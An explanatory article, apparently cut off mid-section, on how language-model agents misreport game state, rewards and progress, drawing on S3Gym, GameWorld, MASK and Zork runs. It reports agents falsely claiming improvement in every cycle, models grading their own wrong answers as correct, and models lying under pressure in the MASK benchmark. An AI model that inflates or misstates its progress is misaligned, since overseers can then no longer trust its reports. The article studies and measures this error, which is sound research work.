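# How accurately language-model agents report game state and progress

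## Game state, self-reports and how their error is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions one after another to reach a goal. Games are a common test for such agents, including Tetris, Minesweeper, text adventures and Pokémon. A self-report is any statement the agent writes about its own situation as it plays, such as what it carries, how many points it has, how much of the game remains or whether it expects to win. Self-reports can be wrong even when the correct answer is on the screen, and an agent that copies a wrong one into its notes may act on it for the rest of the game.

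Games make this error measurable because a game is software that keeps an exact record of where everything is and what has happened. That record is the ground truth, and it does not depend on anything the agent writes. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 34 browser games in which the agent sees a screenshot, while a separate program reads variables such as score, coordinates and lives from the running game. The program uses these variables, 233 across all the games, to determine whether the agent has completed its task. It is an example of a verifier, a program or model that checks an action, an outcome or a report against evidence.

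### How a model plays

A language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text, so it needs software to connect it to a game. This software, called the harness, also supplies the model's observations, tools and memory. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), a set of 70 text puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, uses about the simplest harness possible. The harness sends the model a description of the task and the starting position. The model replies with exactly one legal action, the game applies it, and the harness adds the new position to the conversation. This repeats until the game ends. An episode is one run of a game, from its start to its end or to a step limit.

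A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output. In *DiG-bench*, the context normally includes the whole game history, the current level, and the remaining lives and steps. If the history becomes too long to fit, the harness drops the oldest steps, which happened in 6.1% of runs. Other harnesses keep less from the start. The one in *GameWorld* passes on only the most recent rounds of play. The one in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns the screen into a written table of objects and coordinates, and stores the last several states and actions with the model's own reflection on its latest move. Such reflections, along with summaries and plans, are the agent's notes. A note is a self-report that returns to the context, so a false note becomes part of the evidence for the next decision.

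### Game state, observation and belief state

Suppose an agent in a text adventure picks up a brass key at step 4 and drops it in the kitchen at step 9 to make room for a lamp. At step 15 the agent is standing in a hallway. The screen describes the hallway and a door to the north, and shows a score of 10 out of 50.

The game state is everything true in the game at a given step. For example, the door is locked, the key is on the kitchen floor, the score is 10, and a troll is behind the door. The observation is the part of the game state the agent sees, here the hallway, the door and the score line. The belief state is the agent's current account of the game state. If its notes mention picking up the key but not dropping it, the agent may well believe it still has the key.

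Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) formalize this in *TextWorld*, a toolkit for generating text games. The game has a full internal state, and a function selects from it what the player reads after each command, so quite different states can produce the same text. In their example, which is similar to the hallway, an agent looking at a locked blue chest needs to know whether it came across a blue key earlier, and it cannot tell from the latest observation. In some *DiG-bench* games, different states can also produce the same observation.

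Ideally a belief state would give a probability to each possibility. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, write it as

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the game state at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to then. The condition on $h_t$ matters. With the full history, the probability that the key is in the kitchen is 1, because the drop is on record. If the harness has cut step 9 out of the context and the pick-up survives in the notes, even a perfect reasoner could only guess how likely it is that a player has put a key down since.

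Agents seldom write out probabilities like these unless someone asks for them. They usually write a single account in prose and continue from it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) say the failure occurs when an agent's belief state departs from the true state and the agent keeps acting on that belief. Drift is the growth of the gap between the two states over an episode.

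### Four kinds of report

A self-report can describe the current game state, a single move, progress so far or the future, and each kind must be checked against different ground truth.

| Kind of report | Example from the hallway | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the present state | "I am carrying the brass key" | The inventory in the game's memory at that step |
| Value put on a move | "Taking the lamp earned 5 points" | The points the game awarded for that move |
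| Claim about progress | "I am almost at the end" | The distance to the goal, on a stated measure |
| Forecast of success | "I am 80% sure I will finish" | The outcome, once the episode is over |

The value that an agent puts on its own move is its self-judged score, which *S3Gym* (2026) compares with the reward from the game.

Progress is especially hard to report accurately. It is how far the agent has come towards finishing the game, which can differ from the score, the number of points the game awards. Most text games give points for completing quests and reaching new places, as Côté and colleagues describe, and the reply to a command usually concerns only that command ("This chest is locked!"). An agent can read every line correctly and still have little idea how much of the game is left.

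Even the benchmark's own figure needs a definition. *GameWorld* computes

$$\text{progress} = \frac{q_{\max} - b}{\tau - b}$$

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here $b$ is the starting score, $\tau$ the target, and $q_{\max}$ the best score at any time in the run. Take a task of collecting ten coins. An agent that collects six, loses its last life and restarts with none has a progress of 0.6 for the run, yet if it writes "I have no coins" it is right about the game state. Someone who compared that report with the benchmark's number would record an error that the agent never made. Progress is also a long way from success: the best agent in the main *GameWorld* results averaged 41.9% progress and completed 21.2% of its tasks.

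The clearest figures on how uninformative a progress claim can be come from outside games. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly made changes meant to raise conversion, the share of a site's visitors who take a desired action. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but by an independent measurement, 56% of them brought no gain or a loss. Because the claim was the same every time, nobody could have used it to tell which cycles had brought a gain.

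### Displayed, recoverable or hidden

How serious a false report is depends on what the agent could have known. The score in the hallway is displayed, so the agent only has to read it. The key's location is recoverable because the agent can work it out from the history, or type "inventory" and see that the key is missing. The troll is hidden until the door opens.

An agent that gets the score wrong has failed to read or use what is on the screen, while one that is wrong about the key has failed to reason or to check. An agent that is wrong about the troll may just be unlucky, and the fair criticism is of any confidence it had. Averaging the three conditions into one error rate would mix these separate faults.

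The boundaries depend on the harness as well as the game. Côté and colleagues note that the commands "look" and "inventory" give a player more information, but only about the current room and the player's possessions. Researchers using Jericho, a collection of text adventures for AI agents, often run both commands automatically and add the results to every observation, which moves those facts from recoverable to displayed. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) points out that the player still cannot see the game's object tree or memory array. *TextWorld*, by contrast, can give the agent the complete state.

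### Where a report goes wrong

The agent may misread the observation. Ouyang and colleagues found that agents mislocated obstacles or misjudged which parts of a map they could cross, mostly in cluttered scenes or when part of the scene was out of view. *OSReward* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents that operate ordinary computers, includes misread on-screen text in the same category. The problem also occurs with plain text. *BenchTrace* (2026) uses the term "feedback blindness" for cases in which an agent takes the wrong action despite an explicit warning.

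An agent may rely on a stale fact. Luo and colleagues observe that a long context mixes evidence about past states with the agent's earlier judgments, and nothing marks which of these still hold. An agent may also fail to use information it has. For *OdysseyArena* (2026), researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 27 of them, the agent had gathered the relevant information but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight.

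Agents risk miscounting when a game shows changes but not the running total. Each new total is calculated from the previous one, so an error carries forward. Direct evidence on counting is limited. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that models' moves were mostly legal early in a game but more often invalid or incoherent later, when keeping track of the state matters most. That finding comes from reading transcripts and does not separate counting from other kinds of tracking.

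Bad inference can also cause errors, even when every fact in the context is correct. For example, an agent may open a locked door and conclude that the game is nearly over. Or it may type a command, read "Taken", and assume that it now holds the object it had in mind, although the game prints the same reply for a key and an apple.

Finally, a model's internal activity can carry information about the game that its written report contradicts or leaves out. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from the internal activity. A model's stated confidence can also differ from what it encodes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a figure such as "80% sure" doesn't separate whether the model internally registers its uncertainty from whether it puts that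 uncertainty into words accurately.

An agent can make any of these errors without intending to mislead, so a false report is not by itself evidence of deceit. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the listener accept it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. The agent that wrongly reports having the key, and would report the same under any neutral questioning, is inaccurate but honest. The researchers ask a model about a fact while pressuring it to give a false answer, then ask again neutrally and compare the two answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training but honesty did not, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

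An ordinary game log doesn't include a second, neutral question to check what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. A probe can provide some of that insight, but a mismatch between the probe and the report doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead. *MASK* doesn't test for intent in each case either, but its scenarios are written so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone.

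### Measuring the error

Take $N$ reports, each either true or false, and let $y_i = 1$ if report $i$ agrees with the ground truth and $y_i = 0$ if it does not. Accuracy is the share that are true:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Some reports are numbers, such as a score. If the agent reports $r_i$ and the true value is $g_i$, the bias is the average signed error:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - g_i)$$

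A positive bias in reported scores means that the agent reports higher scores than it achieved, on average. Errors of +5 and −5 cancel out in the bias, so it should be reported alongside the mean absolute error, which ignores sign. For reports with a stated confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the corresponding bias is the average confidence minus the accuracy. Overconfidence means either reporting a better result or stating more confidence than the facts support. Agents can also be underconfident. In *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026), agents judged whether their own answers were correct after seeing feedback from the environment, and underconfidence rates exceeded 44% in multi-turn tasks.

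Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the statement is true. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, in the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the reports into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

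$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of reports in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are their accuracy and average confidence. A bin's calibration gap is the difference between the two.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and what turned out to be true:

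$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The meteorologist Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they expected. His version counts the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice those of the modern form.

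Suppose an agent makes ten reports at 80% confidence and six are true. All ten fall into one bin, and the calibration gap is $|0.6 - 0.8| = 0.20$. Each true report adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ to the Brier sum and each false one adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the Brier score is $(6 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.28$. If the agent had given every report 60% confidence, the score would have been $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap. The remaining 0.24 arises because the agent gave true and false reports the same confidence.

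| Confidence stated for the same ten reports | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% each time | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% each time | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 60% each time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six true, 30% on the four false | +0.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The top row shows how a flat assertion scores when read as certainty. The last two rows show why it is unwise to rely on ECE alone. An agent that says 60% every time has a perfect ECE but doesn't indicate which reports to check. The agent in the bottom row separates true from false completely, yet its ECE is nearly as bad as that of the agent that always says 80%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that the Brier score, unlike ECE, also penalises a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, a single Brier figure mixes calibration with accuracy, so *Fine-grained Approaches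 for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports both.

Ten reports are also a small sample. An agent that is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence would still get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time, so the gap of 0.20 could be due to chance. ECE is even noisier when a small sample is spread over ten bins. The 12% figure also holds only if the reports are independent, and reports within one episode rarely are. If the agent wrongly reports at ten steps in a row that it holds the brass key, it has made one mistake, but a plain count records ten.

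## Seven games in which models score their own moves

A model's score for its own move is easy to check when the game computes a reward for every move. For *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues at ByteDance Seed and two other organisations had seven models play seven text games and score each of their own moves, while a verifier recorded the reward each move earned. They mainly wanted to find out whether an agent can improve from its own experience without being told how well it did. Each model played each game with two different ways of storing that experience, for a total of 98 runs and 116,117 transitions. A transition is one move and the observations before and after it.

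The approach follows *KORGym* (2025), an earlier platform with more than fifty games for testing how models reason.

| Game | What the agent does | What earns points | Most moves per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Predicts where each piece will stand next | Correct positions | 5 |
| Minesweeper | Uncovers or flags cells | Correctly flagged mines, as a share of all mines | 64 |
| Nullify | Combines numbers and arithmetic operators, two at a time | 1 point for cancelling everything to zero | 50 |
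| Plants-vs-Zombies | Places plants to hold off zombies | Probably each turn survived, judging by the scores | 64 |
| Snake | Steers a snake around a grid | 1 point per apple | 64 |
| Tetris | Picks a column and a rotation for each block | 1 point per completed row | 64 |
| Trust Evolution | Collaborates with an opponent or cheats | A payoff in each round | 10 |

A run has 30 practice episodes, mostly under lenient rules. At the start and after every three practice episodes, the model plays three test episodes in a harder version of the game. For example, a snake that hits a wall in practice stays where it is, but in a test the collision ends the episode.

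### A prediction given together with the move

At each step the model reads the current board, the earlier moves of the episode and whatever the harness has kept from previous episodes. It replies with a single line that contains an action and a score. The score is supposed to estimate the points that the action will earn under the rules, not the model's confidence in the action. The game then carries out the move, and the verifier computes the reward without showing it to the model.

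The model therefore sees no score and has to predict its reward, which is harder in some games than in others. In Snake, the board shows the head, the apples and the obstacles, so a careful reader can tell whether the next move will reach an apple. In Trust Evolution, the reward depends on what the opponent chooses at the same moment, so it is harder to predict.

Some evidence of the reward remains visible even when the reward itself is withheld. The next Snake board shows whether the apple has gone, and the next Tetris board shows whether a row has disappeared. Trust Evolution lists the payoffs of earlier rounds. Minesweeper gives less evidence, because a flag looks the same whether or not there is a mine under it. But the harness never prompts the model to correct an earlier score, and the first estimate stays in the history even when the next board contradicts it.

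### The measures and the results

Let $s_i$ be the model's score for move $i$ and $r_i$ the reward from the verifier. Event agreement is the share of moves on which the two agree about whether there was any positive reward at all:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(s_i > 0) = \mathbf{1}(r_i > 0)\bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Over-confidence is the share of all moves for which the model predicted a positive reward but did not get one ($s_i > 0$, $r_i \le 0$). Under-confidence is the share of all moves that earned a positive reward the model did not predict ($s_i \le 0$, $r_i > 0$). Agreement, over-confidence and under-confidence add up to 1. All three are cruder than the calibration measures defined earlier because they don't use stated probabilities.

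Event agreement ignores size: a model that predicts 5 points and gets 1 counts as right. Shi and colleagues therefore add a normalised mean absolute error, or NMAE, which puts scores and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing them:

$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\hat{s}_i - \hat{r}_i\bigr|, \qquad \hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

Here $\min s$ and $\max s$ are the lowest and highest scores that the models gave, and $\hat{r}_i$ is calculated from the rewards in the same way.

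| Game | Agreement | Over-confidence | Under-confidence | NMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 0.881 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.882 |
| Snake | 0.879 | 0.110 | 0.011 | 0.121 |
| Tetris | 0.846 | 0.151 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Nullify | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| Minesweeper | 0.820 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.524 |
| Trust Evolution | 0.665 | 0.291 | 0.044 | 0.392 |
| Chess | 0.496 | 0.365 | 0.139 | 0.141 |

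In five of the seven games, the models more often claimed rewards they had not received than overlooked rewards they had. The exceptions are Minesweeper and Plants-vs-Zombies.

### Chess and Trust Evolution

In the "Chess" task, the prompt shows a 15-by-15 board with pieces labelled by letters. Each piece moves by its own hidden rule, and the model has to work out the rules from a sequence of past boards and predict the next positions of as many pieces as possible. There are 12 pieces in practice and 22 in the tests. The task has almost nothing to do with chess, so the results don't show whether a model can judge a chess position.

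With an agreement of 0.496, the models did worse than an agent that never looked at the board could have done. Either "always zero" or "always positive" would have been right at least half the time, whatever the share of rewarded moves. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model can predict coordinates for every piece and be confident in the prediction even when several pieces are in the wrong place, which would fit the over-confidence of 0.365. The prompt may also have contributed, because it does not explain how correct positions turn into points, so the models had to guess the scale for scoring themselves.

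Trust Evolution is a repeated game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The agent gets 2 points if both players collaborate, gets 3 for cheating an opponent who collaborates, loses 1 for collaborating with an opponent who cheats, and gets 0 if both cheat. Its reward is therefore positive exactly when the opponent collaborates, so event agreement in this game measures how well the model's score predicts the opponent's move. The over-confidence of 0.291 means that in 29% of rounds the score predicted a positive reward but the opponent cheated.

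Some of that may be unfair to the models. Suppose the opponent collaborates with probability $q$. Cheating then earns $3q$ points on average, which is positive unless the opponent is certain to cheat. A model that sensibly reported its average payoff would give a positive score every time it cheated, so it would count as over-confident in every round where the opponent cheated too. The prompt requires a single number but doesn't specify whether to give the most likely reward or the average one. The opponent's strategy is also hidden in the first round, but a model that still expects a habitual cheat to collaborate in the ninth has failed to use the earlier rounds. The published figure combines all these rounds.

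### Tetris and the trouble with zeros

In Tetris, almost all the errors were predictions that a row would clear when it did not. The models made this error on 15.1% of drops, and failed to predict a row that did clear on only 0.2%. The board shows the fixed blocks and the next block, which are enough to work out the right answer given the rule that a full row disappears. The false predictions are therefore errors of spatial reasoning, or perhaps of a bias toward predicting success.

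Most drops in Tetris clear nothing, so an agent that wrote "0" every time would be right most of the time. If one drop in ten cleared a row, that agent's agreement would be 0.90, higher than the models' 0.846, and only about 39% of the rewards the models predicted would have arrived (9.8 out of every 24.9). In any of the games, the models beat the agent that always writes zero only if more than half of the rewards they predict arrive.

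Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the large proportion of moves without reward partly explains the high agreement in the five better games. They do not give that proportion for each game, so the table does not show whether the models did better than always predicting zero in Tetris, Snake or Nullify. This is especially doubtful for Nullify, because it gives a reward at most once per episode, and fewer than a fifth of test episodes across the seven models ended in success. A model can also cancel a pair of numbers in Nullify, which looks like an achievement, but receive no reward because other numbers remain.

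The lenient practice rules make this worse, because playing badly can raise an agent's agreement. A weak player whose snake pushes against a wall can stay there for dozens of moves, and if it writes zero each time, it gets credit for dozens of correct judgments.

### Plants-vs-Zombies: high agreement and a huge error

Plants-vs-Zombies has the highest agreement in the table and by far the largest NMAE, 0.882 out of a maximum of 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that models can recognise whether an action is useful but badly misjudge how useful it is. That may be true, but the way the measure works could also explain the result.

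The formula scales the model's scores by the range of the scores, and the rewards by the range of the rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 on nearly every turn and never higher, but a model once gave a score of 100. When a model correctly predicts a reward of 1, scaling turns its score into 0.01 but leaves the reward at 1. The formula then records an error of 0.99 for each such prediction, so a single outlying score can make thousands of correct ones look badly wrong.

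Rewards in this game were plausibly about 1 per turn. GPT-5.5's opening placement earned 1.0 in one run that the researchers describe, and the best average at any test was 62.7 points in episodes of at most 64 moves. If rewards were usually near 1, frequent positive rewards explain the high agreement better than frequent zeros do, and a model that always wrote "1" would have done well. Shi and colleagues do not report the ranges they used, so the 0.882 does not show that models misjudge the value of their plants.

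The same scaling can make a model's predictions look more accurate than they are. In Snake the NMAE is 0.121, exactly the sum of over- and under-confidence, as expected if nearly all scores and rewards were 0 or 1. In Tetris 15.3% of moves have wrong predictions, but the NMAE is only 0.041. If the largest score on record was four rows, each false claim of one row would count as an error of 0.25 and the total would be about 0.038, so the low NMAE probably reflects the width of the scale more than good judgment.

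The NMAE of 0.524 for Minesweeper may have a simpler cause. The model must give the score of its proposed action, but the prompt defines the score as the share of all mines correctly flagged. A model could reasonably report the running total for the whole board instead of the amount the action adds, which was 0.0625 for a single correct flag in one of the published examples.

### Seven models in one average

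The table also pools models of very different ability. With full history available, GPT-4o collected an average of 0.2 apples per Snake test and GPT-5.5 collected 9.1. On Chess, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.547 with the full history, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.533 with summaries of its past episodes instead. The other five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) averaged no more than 0.11 either way. The Chess agreement of 0.496 covers both ways of storing experience, so it may mainly describe models that could not do the task. Shi and colleagues don't break down judging accuracy by model, so it is unclear whether the two that sometimes succeeded also judged their own moves accurately.

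Most of these models are old by now. *KORGym* had already tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. The direction of the errors is useful, but the rates may not apply to current models.

The games also contribute different amounts of data. A run contains at most 63 episodes, counting practice and tests, so the 14 Chess runs can supply no more than 4,410 transitions and the 14 Trust Evolution runs no more than 8,820. These two games have the worst judging but make up at most 11% of the data. An overall average would mostly describe the long games with many easy zeros, so the results by game are the ones to use.

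### How a self-judged score returns to the agent

In *S³Gym*, a wrong score matters because it stays in the log after the move. For each step, the harness records the board state, the model's action and the model's own score, which appears where the real reward would normally go. The harness then uses the log in one of three ways.

The first method pastes the log of earlier episodes into the context, cutting it if necessary to fit a limit of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The second replaces the log with a list of tips, which the model writes before each new episode to summarise the earlier ones. The scores are meant to guide the summary towards strategies to keep and mistakes to avoid. With both methods, the model still reads the full record of the current episode, including its own scores.

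The third method trains the model on its own play. It keeps actions the model scored highly as examples to imitate, and removes or corrects those it scored low. Shi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that is not one of the seven, and tested it after each of 19 rounds of training. On Plants-vs-Zombies, the score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris scores stayed at zero throughout. The Trust Evolution score rose from 0 to a best of 30, with an average of 8.7 after training. Thirty is the maximum for a ten-round game and requires an opponent who collaborates every time while the agent cheats, so the best score depended partly on luck in which opponents the agent drew.

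The researchers suggest that the collapse on Plants-vs-Zombies may have come from unreliable self-judging, overfitting to the practice episodes, or the difference between practice and test rules. They report no run in which the model trained on the verifier's rewards instead of its own scores, which would have helped to separate these causes.

The scores also cover only the immediate reward, which is a problem even when they are accurate. In Tetris, the drop that completes a row earns 1 and the drops that prepared it earn 0, so a model that scores every drop correctly still produces a log in which the preparation looks worthless.

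Storing experience that the agent has assessed itself is common practice. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists Reflexion, ExpeL and ReasoningBank among the systems that save lessons from past runs for later use. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured what happens to the grades in such a memory, using factual questions in place of games. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. (The method of establishing the right answer varied, so these figures do not rank the models.)

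Asadolahi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an inflated grade gives a wrong memory more influence. The harness may retrieve highly graded memories more often, or it may retrieve memories by similarity alone but show their grades, and the agent then relies more on the highly graded ones. The second effect could occur with the pasted log in *S³Gym*, because the harness includes past steps regardless of their scores but shows each step's score.

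Their model of the resulting feedback loop is short. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, $e_0$ the agent's error rate when its memory is clean, and $\kappa$ the strength with which bad memories cause new errors. The error rate is then $e = e_0 + \kappa p$. If the agent accepts a wrong answer into memory with probability $\ell$ and a right one with probability $s$, the share settles where

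$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

For an agent with $e_0 = 0.4$, $\ell = 0.4$ and $s = 0.9$, 23% of the trusted memories would be wrong if bad memories had no effect on later answers ($\kappa = 0$). Asadolahi and colleagues measured a $\kappa$ of about 0.38 in an agent that writes database queries. At that value, the share of trusted memories that are wrong rises to 33%, and the error rate rises from 40% to about 53%. The grader is equally lenient in both cases, so the increases come entirely from the agent reading back its own mistakes.

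In the Haiku memory, the correlation between stored grade and actual correctness was 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4, a stronger grader, raised it only to 0.32, because GPT-5.4 tended to make errors on the same answers that Haiku had overrated. Checking the answers against retrieved outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

### Did better judging lead to better play?

If false scores in memory do harm, a model that judges its moves well should improve faster. To test this, Shi and colleagues divided the practice episodes into blocks, each running from one test to the next. The correlation between event agreement in a block and the change in test score that followed was −0.010. With NMAE instead of agreement, it was −0.018 (with the sign set so that a positive value would mean that better judging went with more improvement). In individual games, the correlation with agreement ranged from −0.048 in Tetris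 to 0.071 in Minesweeper.

Ten blocks in each of 98 runs give at most 980 pairs, and with that many pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.06 in either direction. The overall result is therefore fairly precise, and event agreement was practically useless for predicting which agents were about to improve. A single game has at most 140 pairs, which widens the margin to about 0.17, so the Minesweeper figure means little.

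This result does not show that accurate scores are worthless or that false ones are harmless, partly because measured improvement is very noisy. GPT-5.5 solved about 55% of its Nullify tests when it had the full log. At that rate, with three episodes per test, the result of an agent whose ability never changed would typically move by about 0.41 from one test to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such noise pushes any measured correlation towards zero. If only a tenth of the variation in measured improvement were real, the result would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17, which is still weak.

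Event agreement is also a poor measure of how well an agent judges its moves, because it depends heavily on the share of zero rewards. An agent that stops dying early and starts collecting apples has more nonzero rewards to predict and more chances to be wrong. Its agreement may fall as its play improves, which would hide a benefit of better judging.

The models may instead have judged well enough but been unable to turn the judgment into a plan, which is closer to the researchers' view. They describe a Snake run in which GPT-4o advised in its summary moving towards food while avoiding walls, obstacles and the snake's body. The advice was correct but did not help, and the test score fell from 1 to 0. In a Chess run, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a detailed summary of the rules and then ended the episode with no points. More accurate scores would not have helped much in either case. Tips did better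 than the full log in 25 of 49 pairings of model and game, and the log did better in 21, so neither form of memory had a clear advantage.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) offers another explanation, from an experiment on records that an agent writes for itself. Marking the records changed the outcome only when the marks correlated with the truth, and in that agent's own loop they did not. Self-judged scores are also marks of this kind. If the scores in a Chess log are no better than a constant answer, small differences in their accuracy from one block to the next are unlikely to matter.

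A correlation is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would require changing only the stored scores, or at least comparing runs with and without the memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) makes the second kind of comparison, using tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. A judge model looks for the first step where the failed run departs from the successful one. It may attribute the failure to a stored item only if there is specific evidence for it, and it can also return the verdict "no link to memory".

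Asadolahi and colleagues did change the scores, lowering those of stored answers that a separate check had flagged as probably wrong. They tested this on BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent turns questions into database queries. The check did not use the correct answers, but about 90% of the stored answers it flagged were wrong. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, so the inflated scores had been lowering it. An otherwise identical agent with no memory reached only 52.4%, so even with the inflated scores, having a memory was slightly better than having none.

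## Zork and other text adventures: score, progress and not noticing being stuck

In *S³Gym*, the harness hid the real reward and the models had to predict it. Text adventures usually show the score, so an agent can read it instead. A prompt in *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) includes an example from a cooking game generated with *TextWorld*. Frying an onion brings the reply "Your score has just gone up by one point", and a status line then shows the room, the score and the number of moves, so "6/35" in the kitchen means 6 points after 35 moves.

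In Zork I, probably the most famous text adventure, the player explores an underground empire and collects treasures to put in a trophy case in a white house. The maximum score is 350 points. An agent can type SCORE to see its points so far and INVENTORY to see what it is carrying, but no command shows how close it is to the end or whether its last fifty moves were useful.

### Forty runs of Zork I

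In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 play Zork I. A script passed the game's output to the model and the model's commands back to the game, and the model could read the whole conversation from the current run. Gerrits also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 with "extended thinking", a setting that gives a model more room to reason before it answers.

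There were two prompts. The basic one told the model little more than that it was playing Zork and should reply only with a command. The advanced one drew on the original manual. It explained the aim of the game, gave advice on strategy and listed the useful commands, including SCORE and INVENTORY. Each model played five times with each prompt. A run ended when the player died or won, when the model replied "I give up", or after 500 moves. (Gerrits lists six configurations, which would make 60 runs at that rate, but gives the total as 40.)

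The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points, and the average across models was below 10% of the maximum. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference, but with five runs per setting, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

ChatGPT scored lowest and never gave up. It issued long series of similar commands that made no progress, and several times it went back and tried to reopen the mailbox at the start of the game, which it had already emptied. The other models also repeated failed actions, though less often. Only Claude replied "I give up", when it seemed to be going in circles.

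Low scores alone are difficult to interpret, because Zork is hard and Gerrits had no human players for comparison. Aiken (2026) ran a small human test in *zork-bench*, and people new to the game got about as far in an hour as most models did in 500 turns. After those 500 turns, most models had collected a couple of treasures and found fewer than half the rooms. The repetition is more informative than the score, since a person would be unlikely to keep reopening an empty mailbox.

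### What a repeated command shows

Gerrits concludes that the models have little ability to monitor their own thinking and recognise when a strategy is failing. The logs are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the models could answer only with a command and nobody asked them for their score or whether they thought they were making progress. A model that reopens the mailbox may have forgotten that it is empty, or it may know that it is stuck and have no better idea.

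Both versions of the prompt contained the sentence "It is a tough game, so don't give up easily", so ChatGPT may have persisted partly because it was following that instruction. Gerrits also did not check whether the games that Claude abandoned could still have been won. The runs are therefore evidence that models go on for a long time without progress and seldom act on the lack of progress, but they do not show that any model misread its score.

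A harness that treats everything a model writes as a game command can hide a model's correct report that it is stuck. In a separate set of Zork runs, Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* gave each model the manual and a written guide to beating the game, plus a map if the model could process images. GPT-4o-mini dropped its lantern just before going through a one-way trap door, then waited in the dark for the rest of the episode. Near the end it wrote "it looks like we're stuck here with no viable options to proceed" and offered to start over. The report was correct but late, and it had no effect because the harness passed it to the game as a command.

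DeepSeek's chat model gave up in these runs, although the prompt had not offered that option. It tried to attack a troll with a sword, found that it had no sword, attacked with its lantern instead, checked its inventory and attacked with the lantern again. It then ordered its character to die and quit after 32 actions. The model believed it had a sword only until the game contradicted it, so it had already recovered from that mistake when it quit.

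The harness can also cause loops. OpenAI's o3-pro at first kept retrying the same command because the software was filtering some of its commands, and the model mostly stopped once the filter was removed. Gerrits's runs used different software, so this doesn't explain what happened with the mailbox, but it is a reason to check what reply the model got before blaming its judgment.

### At the trophy case without the treasures

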